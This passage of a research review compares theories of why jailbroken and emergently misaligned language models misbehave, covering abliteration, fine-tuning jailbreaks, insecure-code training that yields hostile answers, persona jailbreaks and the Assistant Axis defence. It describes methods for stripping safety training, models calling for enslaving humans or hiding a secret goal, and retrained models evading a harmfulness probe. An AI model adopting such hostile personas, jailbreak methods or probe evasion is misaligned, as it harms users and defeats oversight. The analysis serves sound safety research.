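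A model this close to the chat model may also be close to the pretrained one. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that when a chat model read text it hadn't written, its activations encoded most features along directions similar to the pretrained model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When it generated its own text, the similarities turned negative. Kabir and Tiganj compared activations on prompts, which none of the models had written, so the pretrained models might have looked much like the chat models too. Including them would have shown how far the chat and jailbroken models each were from the pretrained ones. Comparing activations while each model wrote its own answer would probably have revealed even more.

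Scores for the pretrained models would also help interpret the ability tests. Pretrained models are often bad at following exact instructions, so the example-trained models' lower scores on that task could mean either reversion or damage. The passage-continuation test better separates the two, because choosing a plausible next sentence is close to what pretraining teaches. A model returning to its pretrained state should keep that ability or improve. Example-trained Llama fell from 71.7 to 49.5 per cent, which looks like damage.

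Reward-trained Qwen's score on the same test rose from 65.7 to 71.7 per cent. This is the only hint in the ability scores that a model became more like its base model, and it is weak because reward-trained Llama got worse. Without the pretrained Qwen's score under the same conditions, it isn't clear whether the gain brought the reward-trained model closer to the pretrained one.

### Repairing the jailbroken models

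If an attack only blocks refusal, restoring the refusal direction should bring refusals back. Kabir and Tiganj took a direction v, scaled to length one, from the original chat model. They measured how strongly it was present in the chat model's activations on a request (α_chat) and in the jailbroken model's (α_jail), then corrected the jailbroken model's activation h:

h′ = h + λ (α_chat − α_jail) v

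Setting λ = 1 restores exactly the original amount of the refusal direction in the activation and leaves everything else unchanged. Larger values of λ result in more than the original amount.

The correction restored refusals well after abliteration, partly after reward training and hardly at all after training on examples. The first result is almost guaranteed, since the correction puts back what the edit removed. The reward-trained models had kept much of their refusal signal, so the correction had less to restore. Their training seems to have weakened the link between that signal and the answer. The method needs the original model's activations on every request, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical repair.

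Further training is more practical, but its results are mixed. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, retrained abliterated models on ordinary instructions and harmless answers. This recovered between 40.5 and 69.8 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' refusals. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that most training methods did little to make misaligned models safe again. One attempt cut Llama 3.1's average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78.

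Some retraining only appears to repair a model. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes retraining models that lack a working refusal mechanism, using a linear probe to penalise harmful activations. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to shift their activations past its threshold and kept writing mostly harmful text. Models' self-reports aren't reliable either. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), smaller models rated themselves as less harmful after retraining, but their behaviour had not improved as much.

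### Why training on examples did so much damage

The damage might come from jailbreaking itself or from heavy training on a small, narrow dataset. Kabir and Tiganj's results are evidence against the first explanation, because the other two methods produced at least as much compliance without the collapse. Narrow subject matter is also an unlikely cause, since reward training used the same kinds of requests.

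Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that stopping training earlier left the example-trained models noticeably less compliant, while continuing damaged them more. They did not repeat their runs or match the intensity of the two kinds of training, so the exact size of the gap between the two may not mean much.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward training with three intensities of example training on the same requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gentlest example training lowered the mathematics score from 89.4 to 87.6 per cent, but the model gave harmful answers to only 22.75 per cent of HarmBench requests. The two stronger versions raised the harmful share to 38.25 and 44.00 per cent, but lowered the mathematics score to 33.2 and 49.4 per cent respectively. Reward training raised the harmful share to 45.00 per cent and left the mathematics score at 89.2 per cent. *Bait*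 (2026) reports that several other groups have also found that reward training can break safety while preserving ability.

The trade-off was much milder in another chat model, Ministral-8B. The gentlest form of training on examples roughly doubled its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, from 21.50 to 42.75 per cent. Its general knowledge score fell by about four points, but its mathematics score rose slightly, from 73.0 to 74.2, so a model can learn to comply from examples without losing its ability to reason.

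Halloran's comparison of example training with abliteration in six models suggests that training data can damage a model even when most of it is harmless. Most of the examples were harmless book passages to complete, and a small share were harmful answers. Training on them cut average ability by 13.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for abliteration. It also raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries that contained factual errors from 54.7 to 96.7 per cent, while abliteration lowered it to 43.3 per cent.

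Reversion to base-model behaviour might explain some of this, because completing books resembles pretraining more than conversation does. But Llama's score for choosing how a passage continues also fell here, from 79.6 to 70.9 per cent.

Halloran may have tested one pretrained model by accident. The paper's list of instruction-tuned models includes "Qwen2.5-14B", which is Alibaba's name for the pretrained version, and that model scored far below the other two on following instructions. If it was the pretrained version, abliteration cut a pretrained model's refusal rate from 80.5 to 22.4 per cent and left its abilities almost unchanged.

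The damage most likely came from making the models imitate answers they would not have written themselves. Reward training, by contrast, mostly reinforces answers the model can already produce. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) kept the content of the training examples fixed and changed only which model wrote the reasoning. Training on text from another model damaged the trained model's abilities, and mixing in harmless answers it had written itself recovered most of the loss.

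*RL's Razor* (2025) explains the difference through KL divergence, which measures how far training moves a model's predictions on the new task from where they began. Models lose more of their other abilities as this divergence grows, and reward training tends to keep it smaller. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same advantage for reward training but only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities. It also found that models forgot less when their training examples came from a reward-trained model.

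That last result suggests a direct test for jailbreaks. Researchers could collect harmful answers from the reward-trained Llama and train a fresh copy of the original chat model on them. If the copy complied and could still do mathematics, the collapse in Kabir and Tiganj's example-trained Llama would be due to the source of its training answers.

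## Models trained on insecure code: old behaviour returning or a new character

Kabir and Tiganj's models learned to comply from harmful requests, but a chat model can also turn hostile after training that contains none. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. Some researchers think the base model's behaviour is coming back, while others think the model has moved to a malicious character. Their dispute has produced a comparison of the base model, the chat model and the altered model, which most jailbreak studies lack.

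### Hostile answers to harmless questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers called for enslaving humans. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rates of misaligned answers at roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open chat model specialised for code. Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as testing a security scanner.

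To check whether this was just a jailbreak, Betley and colleagues also trained a model to accept harmful requests. According to yongzx's blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98 per cent of that model's training examples were harmless and 2 per cent showed an assistant complying with a harmful request. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests more often than this jailbroken model, but it was less safe overall on tests that also covered harmless questions, deception and power-seeking.

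This result is hard to explain as a simple reversion to the base model. Most base models refuse fewer harmful requests than their chat versions, so a model that had lost its post-training should refuse fewer too. Removing only the refusals also wouldn't explain why the model brings up enslaving humans when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse, as another control. At first, 7 per cent of its answers to 44 open prompts counted as misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide to someone with an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions, so the misalignment was serious but narrow. After training on bad advice, the model became broadly misaligned, about as much as the normal one. A lack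 of refusal training therefore doesn't cause broad misalignment on its own, but a model can become broadly misaligned even if it had no refusal training to begin with. The helpful-only model had still gone through the rest of post-training, so it can't stand in for a base model.

### The case for reversion

An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argued that training on insecure code had undone much of GPT-4o's post-training and moved it back towards a plain text predictor. The retrained model often returned nothing when the system prompt was blank. When a user described herself as a Muslim woman and asked what it thought of God, part of its answer began "As a Muslim, I", as though it were continuing her message. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also rated the retrained model's answers far more likely to be human writing than the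 original model's.

The replicators compared the retrained model only with the original GPT-4o, which they call the "base model". A member of Betley's team replied in a comment that models trained on secure code had also become less coherent, and suggested testing whether the insecure-code model was more base-like than the secure-code models.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. Giordani claims that the insecure-code training brings back the base model's behaviour by eroding the alignment added in post-training, rather than creating new misbehaviour.

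The first experiment uses one question and answer from Betley and colleagues, in which an assistant is asked for a wish and replies that it wants to kill humans who are dangerous to it. Giordani ran this text through all three models and added up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The chat model assigned the answer less and less probability as the answer became more unethical. The base and insecure-code models both assigned it much more probability than the chat model did, and their results looked very similar.

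Giordani then compared the 15 most likely next tokens after "I wish I could". The chat model put most of its probability on a few words such as "help" and "provide". The other two models spread theirs more widely, including on "control" and "erase".

Each of these results comes from a single example. The appendix reports the same measurements on 400 examples from each of nine datasets, six of which appear below. A log-probability closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability, and higher entropy means it spreads probability over more tokens.

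| Text | Log-probability: base | Chat | Insecure code | Entropy: base | Chat | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | −57.8 | −91.1 | −39.3 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Truthful answers | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Harmless instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Toxic answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
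| Implicitly toxic answers | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

These averages considerably weaken the evidence from the single examples. The chat model assigns lower probability than the base model to every kind of text, including truthful answers. Its log-probability is 80 per cent further from zero than the base model's on truthful answers, but only 37 per cent further on toxic ones. Giordani acknowledges that there is no significant difference between the harmful and harmless datasets.

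A model can give a hostile answer a high probability and a kind answer a higher one. Suppose a base model gives a hostile answer a log-probability of −30 and a kind answer to the same question −20, while the chat model gives them −60 and −50. The hostile answer is e³⁰ times more likely under the base model than under the chat model, yet in both models the kind answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than the hostile one. Testing for a change in preference therefore requires the probabilities of both answers. Giordani had the data for this test, since one dataset pairs the toxic requests with refusals, but the appendix gives no probabilities for the refusals.

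The table also contains evidence against reversion. On eight of the nine datasets, the insecure-code model gave the text even more probability than the base model did. On all nine, its entropy was closer to the chat model's than to the base model's, so the wide spread of predictions after "I wish I could" was not typical. Training on insecure code seems to have raised the probability that the chat model gives to other people's text, but its predictions kept most of their narrowness.

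### Losses, gradients and layers

Giordani next examined what the chat model would learn from insecure code, using two datasets with identical code in the answers. In one, the user makes an ordinary request, and in the other the user asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose. For each example, Giordani recorded the chat model's loss on the first 64 tokens of the answer and, separately, the gradient for one set of weights near the output, which is the direction in which training would move them. Results were similar within each dataset but unrelated or opposite between the two, which Giordani takes as a sign that the two kinds of training pull the model in opposing directions.

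"Opposing" is too strong, because Giordani subtracted the average before comparing. If that average covers both datasets, as the description suggests, any consistent difference between them will look like opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in exactly opposite directions.

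The user's stated reason still changes what the model would learn from the same code. The persona account predicts this too. Marks and colleagues argue that slipping a flaw into someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, while supplying one on request is only evidence of following instructions.

The layer analysis bears more directly on reversion. At each layer, Giordani averaged the activations of the chat and base models on insecure code and took the difference as an "alignment direction":

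v = mean activation of the chat model − mean activation of the base model

Projecting each model's activations onto v places the model on a line from base to chat. In the early layers, the insecure-code model was close to the chat model. From around layer 30, it drifted towards the base model. The appendix reports the same pattern on ordinary code, truthful answers and toxic text.

Giordani calls this the strongest evidence for erosion, but v captures everything post-training changed, including tone and layout. The projection also ignores any other movement, so a model could move towards the base model along v while moving far away from it in other directions. Without a model trained on secure code for comparison, nobody could tell whether the flaws caused the drift or whether training on any code would have.

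Finally, Giordani looked for a reason why code should affect conversation. The analysis measured how post-training had changed the final layer's activations on insecure code and on toxic answers, then extracted the main directions of change for each. The second direction for code closely matched the first for toxic answers, which suggests that post-training handles both partly through the same mechanism. In the appendix, Giordani reports that the corresponding direction for refusals was strongly opposite and takes this as further support. But singular value decomposition assigns plus and minus signs arbitrarily, so an opposite direction counts as the same axis. Since refusals share that axis, it looks less specific to harm.

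### A toxic character in GPT-4o

To find what the training had added, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining data, so its features describe things the model had learned to represent before it became an assistant. Then they compared the features' activity in GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code.

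From about two million features, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding it to GPT-4o's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones.

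Their explanation is a version of the persona account. A model can easily learn to predict bad training answers by making a nasty character from pretraining more active, but this also brings out that character's other habits. Some independent support comes from reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after reward training for bad answers.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a simpler tool for the same purpose. Like the refusal direction, a persona vector is the difference between two average activations, one for answers that show a trait, such as malice, and one for answers that don't. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues found that adding such a vector during fine-tuning stopped the model from acquiring the trait. The vector already supplied the trait, so training pushed the weights less toward producing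 it.

Removing the direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. Subtracting random directions of the same size caused no such rise. Training apparently compensated by moving the model further towards the character, which would be strange if training were only weakening old safeguards.

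The new character and the loss of the old one occur together. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature whose activity fell most was one that is most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. However, many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. It therefore seems that losing the assistant's features removes a protection, while the toxic features cause most of the misalignment.

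Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same combination in four open chat models. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity fell. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on them did. Training on existing text about villains therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the villainy may have to appear in an assistant's answers.

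"A character" may be too simple a description, though, because the behaviour varies with the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often wrote about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction from each of four kinds of training and found only modest overlap between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.27 between code and medical advice and 0.12 or less for every other pair.

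### Training the base model on the same data

Both explanations trace the hostile text to pretraining, but they disagree about the effect of training on insecure code. If this training erodes alignment, the whole range of base-model behaviour should return, and a base model given the same training should change little because it has little alignment to lose. If the training strengthens one character, it should also make a base model hostile.

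Drake and Eberstadt ran this test on the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a general model from the same family as Giordani's. They trained both versions on the same data, either by adding a low-rank update like the one Morris used on gpt-oss or by changing all the weights. The table shows the percentage of answers to Betley and colleagues' open questions that were both coherent and misaligned.

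| Training | Pretrained model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, low-rank update | 1.84 | 3.41 |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Bad medical advice, all weights | 21.25 | 22.12 |
| Good medical advice, all weights | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The medical results are the clearest. Training on bad advice made the pretrained model about as hostile as the chat model, so post-training made almost no difference. The pretrained model also rarely gave hostile answers after training on good advice. Returning the chat model to its pretrained state would therefore probably not be enough to make a fifth of its answers hostile. The code results show the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller.

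Drake and Eberstadt also ran the control that Giordani lacked. They built a similar base-to-chat direction and measured how far training moved each chat model along it. The cosine similarity between this direction and the models' overall movement was between −0.75 and −0.80, so about 56% to 64% of the movement, measured by squared length, was back towards the base model. This held for both secure and insecure code and for both training methods. The drift Giordani found is therefore real, but it also occurs in models that stay well behaved.

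Only the low-rank update on insecure code moved the model towards the misaligned character, and this movement made up about 1 per cent of the squared movement in the chat model. Even a component this small could matter, because adding the misaligned character's direction to a different model raised misaligned answers to 2.8 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. The measurement of movement is partly circular because Drake and Eberstadt derived the direction from the low-rank insecure-code models, but the adding and removing experiments are not.

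The pretrained model's activations already distinguish misaligned from aligned answers, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when researchers strengthen the direction in that model. One passage reports mostly incoherent text, while another reports that, at recalibrated strengths, the pretrained model gave misaligned answers and the chat models resisted.

Calling the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 a "base" model is again questionable, because its pretraining data included text from earlier Qwen chat models. It may already have had a rudimentary assistant for the insecure-code training to corrupt. Repeating the experiment on a base model pretrained on little chatbot text would deal with this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a partial check, reporting emergent misalignment in all four of its models, whether their pretraining data was unfiltered, filtered or enriched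 with material meant to encourage alignment. However, all four had gone through post-training.

### Erosion, damage and repair in later studies

Some later work still favours erosion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested many open models and found that those better aligned at the start deteriorated more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. It explains this through Giordani's shared direction, since a model whose alignment depends heavily on one direction can lose more of it if training disrupts that direction. But models with higher starting scores also have more room to drop, which could produce the same correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests a compromise, in which a shift towards a toxic personality is a rise in the probability of bad tokens that the pretrained model already considered possible. That may be true, but it doesn't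 explain why the probability of those tokens rises more than that of others.

Other results look more like impairment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that coherence fell in all eight open models it tested. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the altered models could still play different characters. They had four chat models answer a questionnaire about morality in 100 roles, ten times per question. (Their "base" models are the chat models before training on insecure code.) After that training, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48 per cent.

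The models' answers also became less repeatable within a role. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the instability. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. Their inconsistency fits badly with the idea that they settled into a single, stable malicious character. It also fits badly with a return to base-model behaviour, if base models are good at simulating many different people, though Costa and Vicente didn't test a base model.

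How easily researchers can reverse the effect might show whether the assistant is still there. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. Those examples don't teach a model to treat people well, so they can hardly have rebuilt an assistant that had been lost. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such fast recovery. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch between the two states repeatedly.

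Recovery can be incomplete too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1 per cent of the time, but still gave many to two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the coding data. A learned link between coding and a bad character would explain this better than eroded alignment, which wouldn't obviously come and go with the mention of code.

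### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Nobody has yet compared free-form answers from all four models: the pretrained model, the chat model, and chat models trained on secure and insecure code. A comparison should give each model the same open-ended questions in the same format, including an introduction that sets up the pretrained model as an assistant. Researchers could then count hostile answers and harmless base-model habits, such as continuing past the end of an answer or writing the user's next message.

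If training on insecure code brings back the base model's behaviour, the insecure-code model should resemble the base model more than the secure-code model does, in its harmless habits as well as its hostile answers. If the training strengthens a character, the insecure-code model should be more hostile than the base model but share no more of its other habits than the secure-code model does. Measuring the probability that each of the four models gives to a kind and a hostile answer to each question would also show whether the insecure-code model now favours hostile answers over kind ones or only gives higher probability to unfamiliar text in general.

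## Jailbreaks that give the model another character

Training on insecure code may move a chat model towards a hostile character, and an attacker can try to do the same with a prompt. A persona jailbreak tells the model to be someone who would happily answer a forbidden question, such as a fraudster or a chatbot without rules. A transcript alone doesn't show whether the model has left its usual character, even though the persona account seems to fit these attacks by definition. An assistant that had only lost its refusals could also play a fraudster on request, as an actor would.

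Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for evidence in the activations of three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Mapping the characters a model can play

With help from Claude, Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, ranging from gamer and consultant to oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions to play it with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Different characters might answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the answers that didn't play the role and averaged the chat model's activations over all the tokens of the rest to get a "role vector" for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its ordinary self.

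They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The researchers used only the role vectors to find these directions and added the ordinary assistant afterwards. It was within 3 per cent of one end of the first direction, but at least 27 per cent of the way from the nearest end on each of the next nine. The main way a model's characters differ is therefore roughly in how far they are from the default assistant.

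That result depends on the list of roles, and in Llama 3.1 70B the first direction didn't clearly pick out assistant-like characters. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

a = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

In the middle layer of all three models, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first direction. The axis separates the assistant from other characters by construction, so it is more informative to look at what happens when a model's activations move along it.

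### Persona jailbreaks and the way back

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from an existing dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time with the persona prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent with the questions alone.

The gap overstates how many refusals the prompts broke, because some of the questions are harmless by themselves. In one pair, the persona is a business owner who evades taxes, and the question is how to reduce overhead costs, which an ordinary assistant would have no reason to refuse. Qwen, in character, recommended shell companies. Removing the assistant's refusals wouldn't by itself make it volunteer tax evasion, so the harmful advice came from the role.

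A second experiment tested whether a role carries over to the next question. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was near the assistant end.

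With correlations of that size, distance from the assistant accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. If it were still the assistant and had only lost its refusals, it should have helped as either character. Part of the difference may come from the questions, though, since some address the model as a criminal and ask about things like its ransomware attacks, which don't fit an angel.

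The effect of a persona prompt can also wear off. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position on the axis dropped, and then dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose again when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these requests, Qwen was back in its normal range. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but now it refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

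This was a single conversation, but a larger analysis supports the same conclusion. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of a message predicted well where the model's next answer would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer (0.10). The model's character seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. Abliteration is different, because asking an abliterated model ordinary questions would not restore its refusals.

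Users can also move a model away from the assistant end without meaning to. All three models stayed near that end in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one of these, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

### Pushing a model away from the assistant

To test cause and effect, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis at every token. They chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models usually play while still identifying as an AI, and asked questions like "Who are you?"

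A modest push away from the assistant made the models drop that admission. Qwen, playing an economist, stopped saying that Alibaba had created it and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma's were more often nonhuman. When pushed harder, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical. Gemma, playing a statistician, called itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel" when asked whether it was a language model.

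If the reversion account is right, a model steered away from the assistant should start continuing documents, as Morris's retrained gpt-oss did. In the published examples, the steered models instead kept answering the user in the first person, as a character. This favours the persona account, but the test was somewhat biased towards it. The steering axis points from the assistant to the average of many role-playing answers, so a model pushed along it will unsurprisingly play a role. The chat format was also still in place. The directions built by Giordani and by Drake and Eberstadt run from the chat model to its base model, so steering along them would be a fairer test of reversion.

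Steering towards the assistant character made persona jailbreaks much less successful, mostly without causing refusals. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate only slightly, perhaps because the prompts had already moved the models most of the way out of that character.

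### The axis in base models

Google also published the base version of Gemma 2 27B, so Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on it. Its three main directions were close to the chat model's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. For each role, the two models' vectors had a similarity above 0.99. The researchers conclude that the model probably learned these distinctions between characters in pretraining.

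However, the base model only read answers that the chat model had written, so both models processed identical text. Any model that predicts text well can recognize a pirate's speech. The comparison shows that the base model can recognize the same characters, but it gives little evidence about which of them the base model would play. Reading and writing may differ considerably here, as they did in *From Simulation to Enaction*.

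Another experiment provides stronger evidence because base models wrote the text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The researchers infer that the Assistant developed mainly from helpful human characters, and that associations such as being an AI came later.

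The base model and the chat model can both represent a wide range of characters, and post-training mainly changed which one the chat model starts from. A persona jailbreak therefore doesn't have to restore anything that post-training removed. Lu and colleagues don't report where an unsteered base model sits on the axis when it writes freely, so it is unknown whether a persona jailbreak moves a chat model towards its base model or past it.

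### Keeping the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also used the axis as a defence, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for how strongly the assistant direction is present in an activation h:

h′ = h + v · max(τ − v · h, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and the activation's component along v is 3, capping adds 2. If the component is 7, capping changes nothing. Unlike steering, capping doesn't alter the model's activations while it behaves normally.

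The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at the 25th percentile of the values in the original role-playing and default answers. They cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the rates started between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent, a cut of that size would leave them at roughly 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers picked these settings from many others by their scores on the same kinds of test, so the method may work less well against new attacks.

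When Lu and colleagues replayed the insider-trading conversation with Qwen's activations capped, the model still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can apparently play a villain while remaining the assistant, and it then behaves much better than one whose activations have left the assistant's range. It is less clear why some attacks still worked under the cap. Either the axis doesn't capture everything that makes up a character, or the assistant itself sometimes complies.

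The cap may also work badly outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts and a smaller set of roles and questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise explains little of the gap.

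Similarity to English was higher for languages with more web pages. The model's ordinary state in the other 30 languages also fell below the English threshold on average. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in all 30, and most in those with the fewest web pages.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that in low-resource languages the assistant already sits closer to role-playing, so an attacker needs to push it less far. This could help explain why translating a harmful request often works as a jailbreak. But the distance between the assistant and the role-playing states also shrinks in these languages, and Qwen played its roles fully in only 38 per cent of answers, compared with 82 per cent in well-resourced languages. Perhaps the model distinguishes characters less sharply in a language it knows poorly, which would be closer to impairment than to a change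 of character.

They also tested a well-known role-playing jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful harmful help 51.1 per cent of the time. Steering most strongly towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9 per cent, and steering most strongly away raised it to 57.7 per cent. Steering away along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. The differences between the axes therefore have a small effect on behaviour, and the English axis remains useful in other languages.

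### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues interpret findings like these using the persona selection model, the theory behind the persona account. Its premises are that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, for example by making it more knowledgeable and helpful. According to Anthropic's summary of the theory, these refinements stay "roughly within the space of existing personas". If both premises hold, chatbot users mainly interact with the Assistant, and its traits should predict the system's behavior.

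The theory also predicts how a character will change. Any text the Assistant produces, whether in a training example or earlier in the conversation, is evidence about what sort of character it is. This is how the theory explains emergent misalignment, and it also applies when someone else writes the start of the Assistant's response. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model this goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, so it was the most familiar goal to give an AI with a secret.

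Some jailbreaks work without changing the character. Marks and colleagues think a model given a meaningless attack string is still playing the Assistant, but badly. The string only has to corrupt the first few words of the answer, because automated searches select strings that make the answer open with agreement. The model then continues as it would after any forced opening.

Marks and colleagues explain some odd mistakes in a similar way. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it did, answered no, and then corrected itself. They guess that the model was trying to combine an Assistant who answers no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic with one who knows arithmetic.

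A model can also stop playing any character. Marks and colleagues count ChatGPT's reciting of text after repeating a word as an example. More recently, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with many lines of Python, apparently because it treated the input as part of a program. The reversion account describes the behaviour well here. The user made no harmful request, and the model wasn't complying with anyone.

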